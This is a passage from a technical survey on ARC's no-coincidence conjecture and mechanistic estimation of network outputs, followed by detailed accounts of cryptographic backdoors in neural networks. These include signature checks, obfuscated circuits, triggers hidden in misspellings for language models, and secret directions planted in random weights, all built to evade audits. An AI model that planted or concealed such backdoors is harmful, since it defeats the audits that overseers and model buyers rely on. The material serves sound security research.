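The reason is that $P(C)$ can encode any question about whether a circuit ever outputs 1. Take an ordinary circuit $D$ on $n$ bits and build a reversible circuit on three blocks $(x,y,z)$ of $n$ bits that leaves everything unchanged if $D(x)=1$ and flips all of $z$ if $D(x)=0$. An input with $z=0$ then gives an output ending in zeros exactly when $D(x)=1$. The new circuit therefore has the property if and only if $D$ never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote states this equivalence the wrong way round, but the reduction works.)

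Like most complexity theorists, ARC believes that NP and coNP differ. It considers its own conjecture far more plausible than their being equal, because nearly all random objects look random, though a few do not. A verifier could start by counting the gates of each type and treat any circuit with unusual proportions as possibly structured. It would rarely be wrong about a random circuit, but an exact verifier, which must always be right, could not use this shortcut.

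The estimate $e^{-2^n}$ relies on the belief that sufficiently deep random reversible circuits are *pseudorandom permutations*, the equivalent for shuffles of pseudorandom functions. Hilton, an ARC researcher, calls the rarity of $P$ a very weak consequence of this belief, and thinks ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if $P$ were not rare.

The published discussion does not address a gap here. A polynomial-time test would almost never find a violation of $P$, so if someone altered a pseudorandom permutation to give it the property, no such test would detect the change. A family of circuits can therefore meet the usual definition of pseudorandomness even if every circuit in it has the property. To conclude that the property is rare, we must also assume that the circuits are pseudorandom against tests that take about $2^n$ steps, which is a stronger assumption, though a plausible one.

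### Attempts to refute it

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and later published it for discussion. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one of its authors says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

One commenter objected that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, so some outrageous coincidences surely have no short explanation. The authors answered that an explanation can be heuristic, and that the verifier only has to separate circuits that might have the property from random ones. The commenter replied that any fixed system of heuristics has blind spots, just as Gödel showed for formal proof. In the commenter's view, most true statements about simple programs have no better explanation than "we ran it and it's true".

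Hilton replied by counting the possible statements. Ten bits can specify about a thousand of them, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. The principle applies only when not even one statement of that length should be true by luck, which is why $P$ has to be so improbable. This answers the point about arbitrary programs but doesn't remove the worry about blind spots, since the conjecture requires a single verifier to recognise every kind of structure that can produce $P$.

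Two other objections were more technical. One was that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates, which flip one bit if two others are both 1, maps the all-zero input to itself. No such circuit has the property, so the conjecture would be trivially true for them. Drawing gates from all 40,320 reversible maps on three bits avoids this. Another commenter argued that nobody could prove a counterexample, because the proof that its circuits have the property would serve as short advice. The authors pointed out that this rules out only proofs that exhibit the circuits. A disproof could show that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying one.

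When a reader asked for positive evidence, the authors reported that they had sampled small reversible circuits with the property and found the structure obvious every time. They did not say how small the circuits were, and they conceded that large circuits might be different. For large circuits, they rely on the intuition that motivated the conjecture.

The 99% seemed arbitrary to several readers, and one of them later proved that, under an extra assumption, it can be replaced with any higher percentage below 100%. A circuit is a *mistake* if it lacks the property but the verifier accepts it with some advice. Deciding whether a circuit lacks the property is NP-complete, so there is an efficient translation that turns mistakes into circuits without the property and all other circuits into circuits with it. The new verifier requires advice for both the circuit and its translation. Circuits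 with the property still pass both checks, but some mistakes fail the second.

If each round eliminates at least a fraction $\delta$ of the remaining mistakes, $m$ rounds reduce their share to at most $0.01(1-\delta)^m$. With $\delta=0.1$, 44 rounds are enough to get from 1% to 0.01%. The assumption is unproved, and it could fail if the translation preserved whatever caused the verifier's error. The computation required also rises steeply, since each round translates circuits that earlier rounds have already enlarged.

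The conjecture is unlikely to be proved or disproved soon. If NP equalled coNP, an exact verifier would exist and the conjecture would hold. A disproof would therefore show that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ. If the conjecture is true, ARC expects it to be unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

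### Matching what sampling can do

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. ARC's more recent work judges an algorithm by how well it estimates a network's average output, a standard that ARC can test on networks directly. The obvious method is to run the network on random inputs and average the results. With $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, the expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output.

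Knowing the structure can make the probability of a rare event much easier to estimate than it is by sampling alone. *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating it by plain sampling would take about $10^{18}$ inputs, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million inputs in total.

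The *matching sampling principle* holds that a suitable explanation always allows an estimator to do at least as well as sampling. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with parameters $\theta$. In the first version, there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}$ for each architecture and an explanation $\pi$, not much longer than $\theta$, for each network, such that

$$\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)].$$

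The estimator may take about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and it must be *mechanistic*.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator must deduce a network's average output from its structure and must never assume that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has. Suppose a naive argument suggests that the average output over all $2^n$ inputs is 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs checked. A sampling method would estimate 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would estimate $100/2^n$, because it counts the 100 checked inputs and still assumes an average of 0 for the rest. The estimator may choose at random which inputs to check, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by an ARC researcher.

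An explanation doesn't have to account for everything. Suppose a circuit on 100 bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although we would naively expect 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If it arises because different gates reuse the same inputs, the explanation should include that. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 in 49% of the 1,024 possible cases. That is about 502 cases instead of 512, well within the standard deviation of 16 that coin flips would produce. The explanation should then include the fact that only ten bits matter. The 49% itself is random and can't be explained, so the estimator has to find it by checking the 1,024 cases.

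This example also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. If there is time for only 512 runs, sampling has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Checking 512 different cases and assuming 50% for the others is only modestly better, with an error of about 1.1 points.

The first version has a fatal flaw, because $\pi$ can simply state the answer. ARC therefore adds a second input, the *context* $c$, and requires accuracy on average over random contexts:

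$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

A short explanation can't list the answers for all contexts, so it has to contain something more general. Requiring it to be accurate in every context would be too strict, since a context could itself be an arbitrary program about which $\pi$ contains no information.

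### Explanations that exist but that nobody can find

Both statements so far say only that an explanation exists, which may be of little use if finding it is infeasible. In the tree construction from "Networks that compute pseudorandom functions", a 128-bit key explains all 1,024 stored values, but once the builder has deleted the key, no efficient algorithm can recover it from those values.

Indistinguishability obfuscation would make the problem general. *A Mike's-Eye View* notes that most cryptographers believe it is possible, and that analysing a model's finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if they had been obfuscated this way. A good explanation would still exist, although ARC doesn't spell this out. It could consist of the original program, an explanation of that program and the random bits that the obfuscator used. A verifier could then repeat the obfuscation and compare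 the result with the model's weights.

ARC's conjecture and this obstacle have similar foundations. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues show how to build such obfuscators from a weaker kind that only handles random circuits. Their proof needs a new assumption, which builds on a conjecture by Gowers, that long random reversible circuits are pseudorandom. So if random reversible circuits are as unstructured as ARC's conjecture requires, they may also be useful for hiding explanations.

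ARC responds by watching the training instead of analysing the finished weights. A training algorithm $T$ turns a random seed $s$, which contains all the randomness used in training, into parameters. If the "train and explain" version of the principle holds, every such algorithm has an explaining algorithm $E$ that receives the same seed, takes about as long as $T$ and produces the explanation. The error bound now averages over uniformly random seeds as well as contexts.

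### Whether the seed is enough

The seed clearly helps if the training code plants the structure. Suppose the code uses 128 of its random bits as the key, computes the 1,024 tree values and deletes the key. The explainer has the same random bits, so it can repeat the computation and write the key into the explanation.

The seed helps much less if the code is honest but somebody has replaced its random coins with a string computed from a secret key, as in the attack by Goldwasser and colleagues (see "Backdoors hidden in random weights"). The explainer receives this string but not the key. If efficient tests can't distinguish the string from random coins, no efficient explainer can detect that a key exists. The "train and explain" version guarantees nothing here, because it averages over uniformly random seeds. ARC has not published an analysis of this case, so the next two steps are deductions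 from the definitions.

The estimates themselves would remain fairly accurate. Comparing them with averages over many random inputs is an efficient test of the coins, like those in "Whether the generator or the seed changes what a model learns". Planted strings that pass every efficient test therefore can't make the estimates noticeably worse.

However, an estimate can be this accurate without revealing the backdoor. Triggers are so rare among ordinary inputs that they contribute almost nothing to the average output, so an estimator can miss all of them and still satisfy the error bound. If the planting were treated as part of the training algorithm, the principle would imply that the backdoor has an explanation too, but this requires the secret key, which only the attacker has.

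A similar problem arises if someone tries a million seeds and keeps the one for which the estimator does worst. If the search is part of the training code, the explainer has access to it and can report that the weights are an unusually bad case for the estimator. The estimator can't verify this report, which ARC accepts. ARC also considers requiring advice that the estimator can verify, but the running time then grows by a factor of $|\theta|$, the length of the parameters, and ARC doesn't expect this to be feasible. If the search happened before training, the explainer has access only to the chosen seed. Training logs are therefore a safeguard only if something else guarantees that the seed was chosen at random (see "Guaranteeing honest randomness, and removing a backdoor without finding it").

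### Results on random networks

So far ARC's algorithms compete with sampling mainly on random problems, where there is no learned structure to explain.

| Problem | Status | Time for the estimator | Time for sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection of $k$ random half-spaces in $n$ dimensions | Solved | $k(\log 1/\varepsilon)^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $kn/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Random network of width $n$ and fixed depth | Proved for polynomial activation functions | $n/\varepsilon^2$ if $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$ | $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
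| Two-layer network with a trained second layer | Partial progress as of 2025 | No complete algorithm | $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs |

The times leave out constant factors. The half-space problem is to estimate the probability that a random unit vector has a non-negative inner product with all $k$ given vectors, which is equivalent to estimating how often a layer of ReLU units outputs only zeros. ARC's algorithm adds one vector at a time and keeps the best low-degree polynomial approximation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other random problems, such as estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. As of 2025, ARC had no solution for half-spaces produced by a learning algorithm.

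*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents the main result, an algorithm that uses the weights of one particular random MLP to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs without running it. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network of fully connected layers.

The algorithm follows the distribution of activations from layer to layer in terms of its *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances. Higher-order cumulants are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the activations are from Gaussian. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants in a simple way. The algorithm approximates the activation function with a polynomial. It drops most cumulants above some order $K$, and a higher $K$ gives a more accurate but slower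 estimate.

With $K=2$, the algorithm takes about as much computation as running $n$ samples and reaches a squared error of order $1/n^2$. Sampling would need about $n^2$ samples to reach that error. At width 256, that is about 256 samples' worth of computation instead of 65,536, again ignoring constants. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and four hidden layers, the best versions had lower error than sampling for the same amount of computation, across amounts spanning seven orders of magnitude. Some reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

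The gains were largest for rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, using the compute needed for $N$ samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than $1/N$ with a relative error below 30%. Drawing $N$ ordinary samples would produce no such event 99% of the time.

These savings count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise them for hardware. The algorithms also get worse with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the relative squared error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers of width $n$. If the error actually grows at that rate, going from four layers to 32 at the same width makes it 512 times larger for $K=3$.

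ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge 2026 tested deeper networks. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026), an AI-assisted write-up that later needed an erratum, proposed a correction to keep the method stable at that depth. Entrants reported that sampling methods won the first phase and that plain cumulant methods lost to sampling at width 256 and depth 32. These results are self-reported, but they fit the predicted weakness.

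### Trained networks and the critics

Training breaks the assumption behind these algorithms. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants may matter more than all the low-order ones, so an estimator needs advice about which to track. For two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer, ARC found a way to supply the necessary quantities as advice, and believes that an explainer could learn them during training. As of 2025, ARC could not always sum the resulting infinite series efficiently.

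One idea for the general case is to treat an unusual network as an average one by describing a structured distribution from which its trained weights look like a typical random draw. But ARC concedes that this probably doesn't work as stated. In its example, a network begins by applying a one-way function to its own weights, and the useful structure may lie in the function's output rather than in the weights.

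Critics also dispute how useful an explanation would be. One commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* asked whether "the network has memorised a compressed table of its training data" would count as an explanation of its low error. The authors replied that their explanations would indeed include many facts about the data, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". The commenter thought that this did not address the hard problems, above all recognising which outputs are catastrophic.

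The same example comes up in the discussion of Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a critique of the programme. An explanation has to take some regularities as given and account for others, and it isn't obvious how to choose which. In one reply, a commenter hopes that explanations could be trained with a suitable loss function, so that training would make these trade-offs automatically, as it does for the network. Nobody in the discussion gives such a loss function. In another reply, someone from ARC puts less weight on the full plan and argues that a formal theory of heuristic arguments would be useful even if the plan failed.

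*A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which advice has to communicate a network's structure to an estimator, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

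## Backdoors locked with a secret key

A trainer who writes part of a network directly can install a backdoor whose trigger condition is infeasible to learn, which can't be done by poisoning the training data. This works for any classifier whose inputs have room for a digital signature. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, nobody without the secret key can find even one trigger.

### The definition and its honest baseline

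Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. $\mathrm{Backdoor}$ replaces honest training, and $\mathrm{Activate}$ uses the backdoor key $\mathsf{bk}$ to make triggers. For every input $x$ in some set $S$, the trigger $\mathrm{Activate}(x;\mathsf{bk})$ must lie within distance $\gamma$ of $x$, in a chosen norm, and receive the opposite label from $x$.

If the model outputs a number between $-1$ and $1$ instead of a label, the attacker also chooses a target, $+1$ or $-1$, and the output must be within $\beta$ of it.

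Undetectability, whether black-box or white-box, is defined relative to a particular honest training algorithm, $\mathrm{Train}$, and must hold for every data distribution. The definition puts no other limit on the attacker, who may change the data, the weights or the random coins. The choice of $\mathrm{Train}$ matters a lot because a network can be indistinguishable from the outputs of one honest algorithm but look very different from those of another.

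Query testing can't certify that a model from an untrusted trainer is robust to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Suppose $\mathrm{Train}$ always returned classifiers with no adversarial examples. A black-box undetectable backdoor for $\mathrm{Train}$ would give a classifier with a trigger close to every input in $S$, and no efficient tester could tell it from the robust one through queries.

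### A checksum as the lock

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a version that needs no cryptography. Take any network $N$ with $d$ inputs, divide the inputs into $n$ groups $I_1,\dots,I_n$, and choose a secret random bit $v_i$ for each group. The checksum holds if

$$\bigoplus_{j\in I_i}\mathrm{sgn}(x_j)=v_i\quad\text{for every } i,$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}$ is 1 for non-negative numbers and 0 for negative ones, and $\oplus$ adds modulo 2. The altered network computes $N(x)$ and the checksum side by side. It outputs $N(x)$ if the checksum fails and the sign of one designated input if it holds.

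Suppose six inputs, in three groups of two, have the signs 10, 11 and 01, so the group parities are 1, 0 and 1. If the secret bits are 1, 1 and 0, the key holder can make the checksum hold by flipping one sign in the second group and one in the third. In general, the key holder flips at most $n$ signs, plus one to choose the output, without changing any magnitudes.

For any fixed input, the checksum holds with probability $2^{-n}$ over the choice of secret bits. The altered network gives the same answers as $N$ until an auditor queries a trigger, so $q$ queries give an advantage of at most $q/2^n$ in telling the two networks apart. With $n=128$ and $2^{40}$ queries, the advantage is at most $2^{-88}$, even for an auditor with unlimited computing power. The checksum is therefore already black-box undetectable without any unproved assumption.

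Its weakness is that both the weights and the triggers leak the secret. Anyone who reads the weights can find the groups and the bits $v_i$ and then make triggers at will. Someone who knows only the groups can recover the secret bits from a single trigger by computing its group parities. Even if the groups are unknown, all triggers satisfy the same $n$ linear equations modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination can recover the equations from roughly $d$ sufficiently varied triggers.

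### Why finding a trigger means forging a signature

In a *digital signature scheme*, the owner generates a secret signing key $\mathsf{sk}$ and a public verification key $\mathsf{vk}$. The owner uses $\mathsf{sk}$ to compute a signature $\sigma$ on a message $m$, and anyone with $\mathsf{vk}$ can check that $\sigma$ is valid for $m$. The scheme is *strongly unforgeable* if no efficient algorithm without $\mathsf{sk}$ can produce a new valid pair of message and signature, even after receiving signatures on messages of its choice. Such schemes exist if one-way functions do.

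For the backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues split an input into three parts: the main content $w$, one bit $y$ and a block $\sigma$ as long as a signature. Given any model $h$, the backdoored model is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }(w,y)\text{ under }\mathsf{vk},\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The backdoor key is the signing key. To activate the backdoor, the key's owner sets $y$ to choose the output, signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into the last block. If signatures have $n$ bits, this changes at most $n+1$ bits of the input.

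The bits that hold the signature have to be insignificant, so the attack only works on inputs with enough of them. A signature in Ed25519, a widely used scheme, has 512 bits, or about 154 decimal digits. That is too long for the last few digits of a loan request, but an image has thousands of pixel values whose lowest bits can change without anyone noticing.

Suppose an efficient algorithm, given the complete code of both $h$ and $\tilde h$, has probability $\delta$ of finding an input on which they differ. A forger could then take somebody else's verification key, train a model $h$, build $\tilde h$ with that key and run the algorithm on both. The forger doesn't need the signing key, because $\tilde h$ doesn't contain it. Since the two models can differ only where the signature is valid, any differing input the algorithm finds contains a valid signature that the key's owner never made. The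 forger therefore succeeds with probability $\delta$, so $\delta$ must be negligible.

Black-box undetectability follows because an auditor who can only query the models gets the same answers from $h$ and $\tilde h$ until a query contains a valid signature, which the auditor would have to forge. The theorem also guarantees more than the definition requires, since even someone who holds the weights can't find a trigger. Signatures are used instead of a checksum because the checksum lacks this property.

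### Triggers that don't help anyone make more

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor *non-replicable* if seeing triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones. In the bank example, a customer who buys one altered application can't use it to alter a friend's application, because the signature covers the rest of the original application and is invalid on any other.

The formal definition of non-replicability compares an adversary who has only the model with one who can also request triggers for inputs of their choice. Each tries to output two inputs, at most $\gamma$ apart, that the model labels differently. The second adversary may not output a trigger they were given. The backdoor is non-replicable if access to triggers raises the best achievable chance of success by only a negligible amount. The definition has to be comparative because many classifiers have ordinary adversarial examples,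 which either adversary might find.

The proof again relies on the fact that an adversary with access to triggers can't forge a new valid signature, so any pair they find must rely on an ordinary adversarial example of $h$. Someone without access could also find such a pair by putting their own verification key into the model, making the requested triggers with the matching signing key, and running the adversary's algorithm on the result.

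As written, the definition bars received triggers only from the second place in the pair, so an adversary could request a trigger for $x$ and return the same two inputs in reverse order. A small change, barring them from both places, prevents this, and the proof then works.

### Fine-tuning leaves the lock in place

Training the model a little further on the bank's own data probably won't disrupt a backdoor the bank can't find. The signature check rejects every input the bank can produce, and small changes to its weights don't alter that. If the check ends in a ReLU or threshold unit, the gradient for those weights is zero, so training adjusts the classifier around the check and leaves the check unchanged.

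Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for every network $N$ of threshold units with depth $d$, there is a network $N'$ of depth $d+1$ that computes the same function and that gradient descent never changes. $N'$ is about three times as large as $N$ because it runs three copies of $N$ and takes a majority vote. Each component of the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight. Changing a weight in one copy can alter only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The voting unit outputs 1 if the votes add up to at least 3/2. Since the copies always agree, the sum is 0 or 3, so changing the threshold slightly has no effect either. Every component of the gradient is therefore zero.

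The result covers only losses computed from the network's outputs. It doesn't cover pruning, random noise in the weights, or weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks weights directly. A network that didn't respond to training at all would also make a client suspicious. The signature check alone is harder to notice this way because the rest of the model trains normally.

### What the weights give away

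The construction does not hide the signature check. An auditor with the weights can find a component that runs beside the classifier, contains a verification key and can override the classifier. The auditor would still have to forge a signature to make a trigger, but now knows that the model has a backdoor and can cut the connection through which the component takes over. Alternatively, the auditor can leave the connection in place, run the same check on incoming applications and record who uses the backdoor.

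The component that verifies signatures may take some work to recognise. It need not be unusually deep, because every signature scheme has a variant whose check consists of many small local tests followed by one large AND, which fits into constant depth. For some schemes based on lattice problems, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a verification network with only four layers. They think such networks would look more like naturally trained ones but could not prove them undetectable. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) presents a similar intermediate case, in which a defender can't elicit the triggers but the backdoor isn't fully undetectable.

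White-box undetectability requires a different method. The 2022 paper achieves it for two special types of network by tampering with their random weights (see "Backdoors hidden in random weights"). Later work scrambles the whole network instead.

### Hiding the check with obfuscation

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) compiles a circuit into a scrambled circuit that computes the same function. It guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their scrambled versions apart. Cryptographers have candidate constructions, and Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to base one on well-studied assumptions.

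This guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor directly, because the clean and backdoored models disagree on triggers and so compute different functions. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, get around this with a pseudorandom generator $G$ that stretches $\lambda$ bits to $2\lambda$. Let $C$ be the honest model, written as a circuit. For any string $r$ of $2\lambda$ bits, let $C_r$ be a circuit that behaves like $C$ unless the low-order bits of the input contain both a seed $s$ with $G(s)=r$ and a valid signature of the high-order bits. The proof compares the obfuscated versions of three circuits:

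1. The backdoored circuit, for which the attacker picks a secret seed $s^*$ and sets $r=G(s^*)$.
2. The same circuit with a truly random $r$.
3. The honest circuit $C$, with enough idle gates to match the others in size.

Building $C_r$, obfuscating it and running the audit is an efficient test of whether $r$ came from the generator. An auditor who could distinguish the backdoored circuit from one with a random $r$, which is used only in the proof, would therefore break the generator. By the counting argument from the first section, a random $r$ has a seed with probability at most $2^{-\lambda}$. Without a seed, no input can activate the backdoor, so the circuit computes the same function as $C$, and an auditor who could distinguish it from the honest circuit would break the obfuscation. The auditor's advantage against the backdoor is thus at most the sum of $2^{-\lambda}$ and the advantages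 against the generator and the obfuscation, all of which are negligible.

Here, the signature instead prevents anyone with a leaked trigger from making more, which would otherwise be possible because every trigger contains the same seed $s^*$. With signatures, the backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

The obfuscated circuits also have to be converted into neural networks. The honest pipeline trains a network, rounds its inputs to finitely many bits to get a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result into a ReLU network. The attacker does the same but adds the backdoor before obfuscating. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't truncate a number exactly at a given bit. The conversion therefore evaluates several slightly shifted copies of the input and takes the median. Because the conversion is efficient, an auditor who could tell the final networks apart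 could also tell the obfuscated circuits apart.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models, where a hidden seed in the prompt switches the model to a second, malicious one. Text has no low-order bits, so they assume some way of hiding a message in ordinary text. In their example, a misspelt word stands for 1 and a correctly spelt word for 0. A random 128-bit seed would then need about 64 misspelt words, which would be easy to notice. They don't claim non-replicability for the language-model version.

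### An honest model that is obfuscated too

The biggest weakness of this result is that the backdoored model is indistinguishable only from an honest model that has gone through the same obfuscator. It would look nothing like a network straight from training. Goldwasser and colleagues had already written that iO is too weak to guarantee white-box undetectability relative to natural training. They made the same objection to earlier work by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, who used obfuscation to disguise models that are wrong on everything outside their training data.

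Kalavasis and colleagues reply that honest firms have reasons to obfuscate their models, such as protecting trade secrets and training data. They compare this to selling software without its source code. But the protection they have in mind, weights that reveal no more than queries do, is stronger than what iO guarantees. Honest firms would also have to pad their models by as much as a backdoor would need, because otherwise size alone could reveal the backdoor. The published proof omits this padding.

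The theorem is therefore mainly a warning to buyers who accept obfuscated models. Having the weights may not help them find a backdoor, and the obfuscation may also hinder other defences (see "Recognising a trigger when it is used"). A buyer who insists on ordinary trained weights can reject an obfuscated model on sight, without checking whether it has a backdoor.

The other objection is the amount of computation iO requires. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls iO "a heavy cryptographic hammer", and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) says that it remains impractical. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as purely theoretical, with polynomial running times that nobody has measured. They leave open whether weaker cryptography would be enough, and whether the practical obfuscation methods that software companies use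 could replace iO.

### Signature backdoors in image classifiers

The signature construction without obfuscation takes little enough computation to run in practice. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, implemented it for image classifiers and also tried three defensive uses. They hid a message and its signature in the lowest bits of an image's pixel values. A decoder extracts both. If the signature is valid, the program moves the classifier's highest score to a wrong class.

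They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes:

| Use | What the figures measure | CIFAR-10, wrong key | CIFAR-10, right key | ImageNet, wrong key | ImageNet, right key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Accuracy on altered test images | 92.29% | 0.80% | 80.11% | 1.03% |
| Watermark | Agreement with the owner's secret labels | 14% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
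| User authentication | Accuracy on test images | 9.91% | 92.26% | 0.09% | 80.11% |
| Leak tracking | Agreement with one user's secret labels | 10.04% | 100% | 0.10% | 100% |

In the attack, "wrong key" means the message and signature were in the wrong pixels. Accuracy then equalled that of a clean model. If the program always worked as described, the attack figures would be exactly zero, and Ngo and colleagues don't explain the remaining 1%.

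The space and time the backdoor needs depend on the signature scheme. An Ed25519 signature fits into the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. A signature in Dilithium2, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, takes about 19,000 bits and fits only into the ImageNet images. With Dilithium2 and the smallest classifier, decoding took up to 25.8 times as long as an ordinary prediction. This ratio was lower for larger classifiers, and Ngo and colleagues expect parallel decoding to reduce it further. Because the decoder has to examine every image, the delay could reveal the backdoor to anyone who times the answers. The definition of black-box undetectability covers only the answers, not their timing.

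The implementation also seems to lose non-replicability. In the theorem, the signature covers the rest of the input, but here it covers only a text chosen by the attacker and the image's true label. Someone who obtained one trigger could therefore copy all its lowest bits into another image of the same size, and the signature would still be valid.

The defensive uses rely on the same check. To watermark a model, the owner assigns secret labels to 100 images and proves ownership by showing that the model reproduces them when it receives valid signatures. For authentication, the model scrambles its outputs unless the user supplies the right key. For leak tracking, each of 100 users gets a copy with its own secret labels, so the owner can trace a leaked copy to its source. Copies matched another user's labels at most 23% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet.

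Further training of the classifier doesn't damage these marks, because the signature check is a separate program. But a thief with the complete program could easily delete the check and keep the classifier, so Ngo and colleagues claim protection only against people who can query the model but don't have its code.

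## Backdoors hidden in random weights

A trainer can hide a backdoor in a network's random weights by altering only the random coins. The trainer still runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and the network has the usual size and shape. Unlike a signature check, this backdoor is not a separate component that an auditor could find and delete. For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient auditor can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights, the training data and the coins.

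If no efficient test can distinguish the adversary's coins from honest ones, then no efficient audit can distinguish the resulting networks, by the reduction in "Whether the generator or the seed changes what a model learns". The hard part of building such a backdoor is finding a distribution of coins that passes every efficient test and also contains a secret the adversary can use.

### Cosine features and a secret direction

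Random Fourier Features, a method by Rahimi and Recht, uses a network with one hidden layer. Each of its $m$ hidden units draws a vector $g_i$ of $d$ independent standard normal numbers and a random phase $b_i$ between 0 and 1. It then computes

$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big).$$

Training fits only the output weights $w_i$ and leaves this layer unchanged. The classifier outputs the sign of $\sum_i w_i\phi_i(x)$. With enough units, it approximates a method that classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples, but with less computation.

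The adversary picks a secret vector $\omega$ as the backdoor key and draws the vectors $g_i$ so that every $\langle g_i,\omega\rangle$ is very close to a half-integer, such as 2.5 or −1.5. Adding $\omega$ to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses the cosine's sign.

Suppose $\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i$ is 0.1 for one unit and 0.3 for the only other unit. The features are $\cos 36°=0.81$ and $\cos 108°=-0.31$. If the inner products with the key are 2.5 and −1.5, the shifted input has the features $\cos 936°=-0.81$ and $\cos(-432°)=0.31$. Both features change sign, so the weighted sum and the answer do too, whatever output weights training has chosen. The adversary therefore doesn't need to interfere with how the output weights are fitted, and the backdoor works even if the fitting method is designed to resist adversarial examples.

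The inner products are only approximately half-integers. If each is within $t$ of a half-integer, each feature differs from its exact negative by at most $2\pi t$. If the vector of output weights has length 1, the error in the sum is at most $2\pi t\sqrt m$, so the answer flips for every input whose original sum exceeds this bound in absolute value. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training leaves a margin that is not too small, and they choose $t$ so that the error stays within that margin.

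The key has only $k$ nonzero entries and a length of $2\sqrt k$, where $k$ can grow as slowly as any fixed power of $d$, such as $d^{1/4}$. A trigger therefore differs from the original input in few places. But unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to replicate, because anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get the key and use it on any other input.

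### Why the weights look Gaussian

The proof relies on *continuous learning with errors* (CLWE), a version of learning with errors that hides a direction in space. Let $s$ be a secret unit vector in $k$ dimensions. Each sample is a pair of a standard Gaussian vector $y$ and a number $z$ between 0 and 1. In the planted case,

$$z=\gamma\langle y,s\rangle+e \bmod 1,$$

where $e$ is a small Gaussian error. In the other case, $z$ is uniformly random and has nothing to do with $y$. The assumption is that no efficient test distinguishes the two cases when $\gamma\ge2\sqrt k$ and the error is not too small. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved that such a test would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in any lattice, a regular grid of points in high-dimensional space. Most cryptographers believe that no such algorithm exists.

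Suppose we keep only the samples with $z$ very close to 1/2, then discard $z$. In the planted case, every remaining $y$ has $\gamma\langle y,s\rangle$ close to a half-integer, as the backdoor requires with $\omega=\gamma s$. These vectors lie in thin parallel slabs, so researchers call their distribution *Gaussian pancakes*. In the other case, the remaining vectors are ordinary Gaussian vectors, because $z$ was independent of them. A test that distinguished pancakes from Gaussian vectors would therefore solve CLWE.

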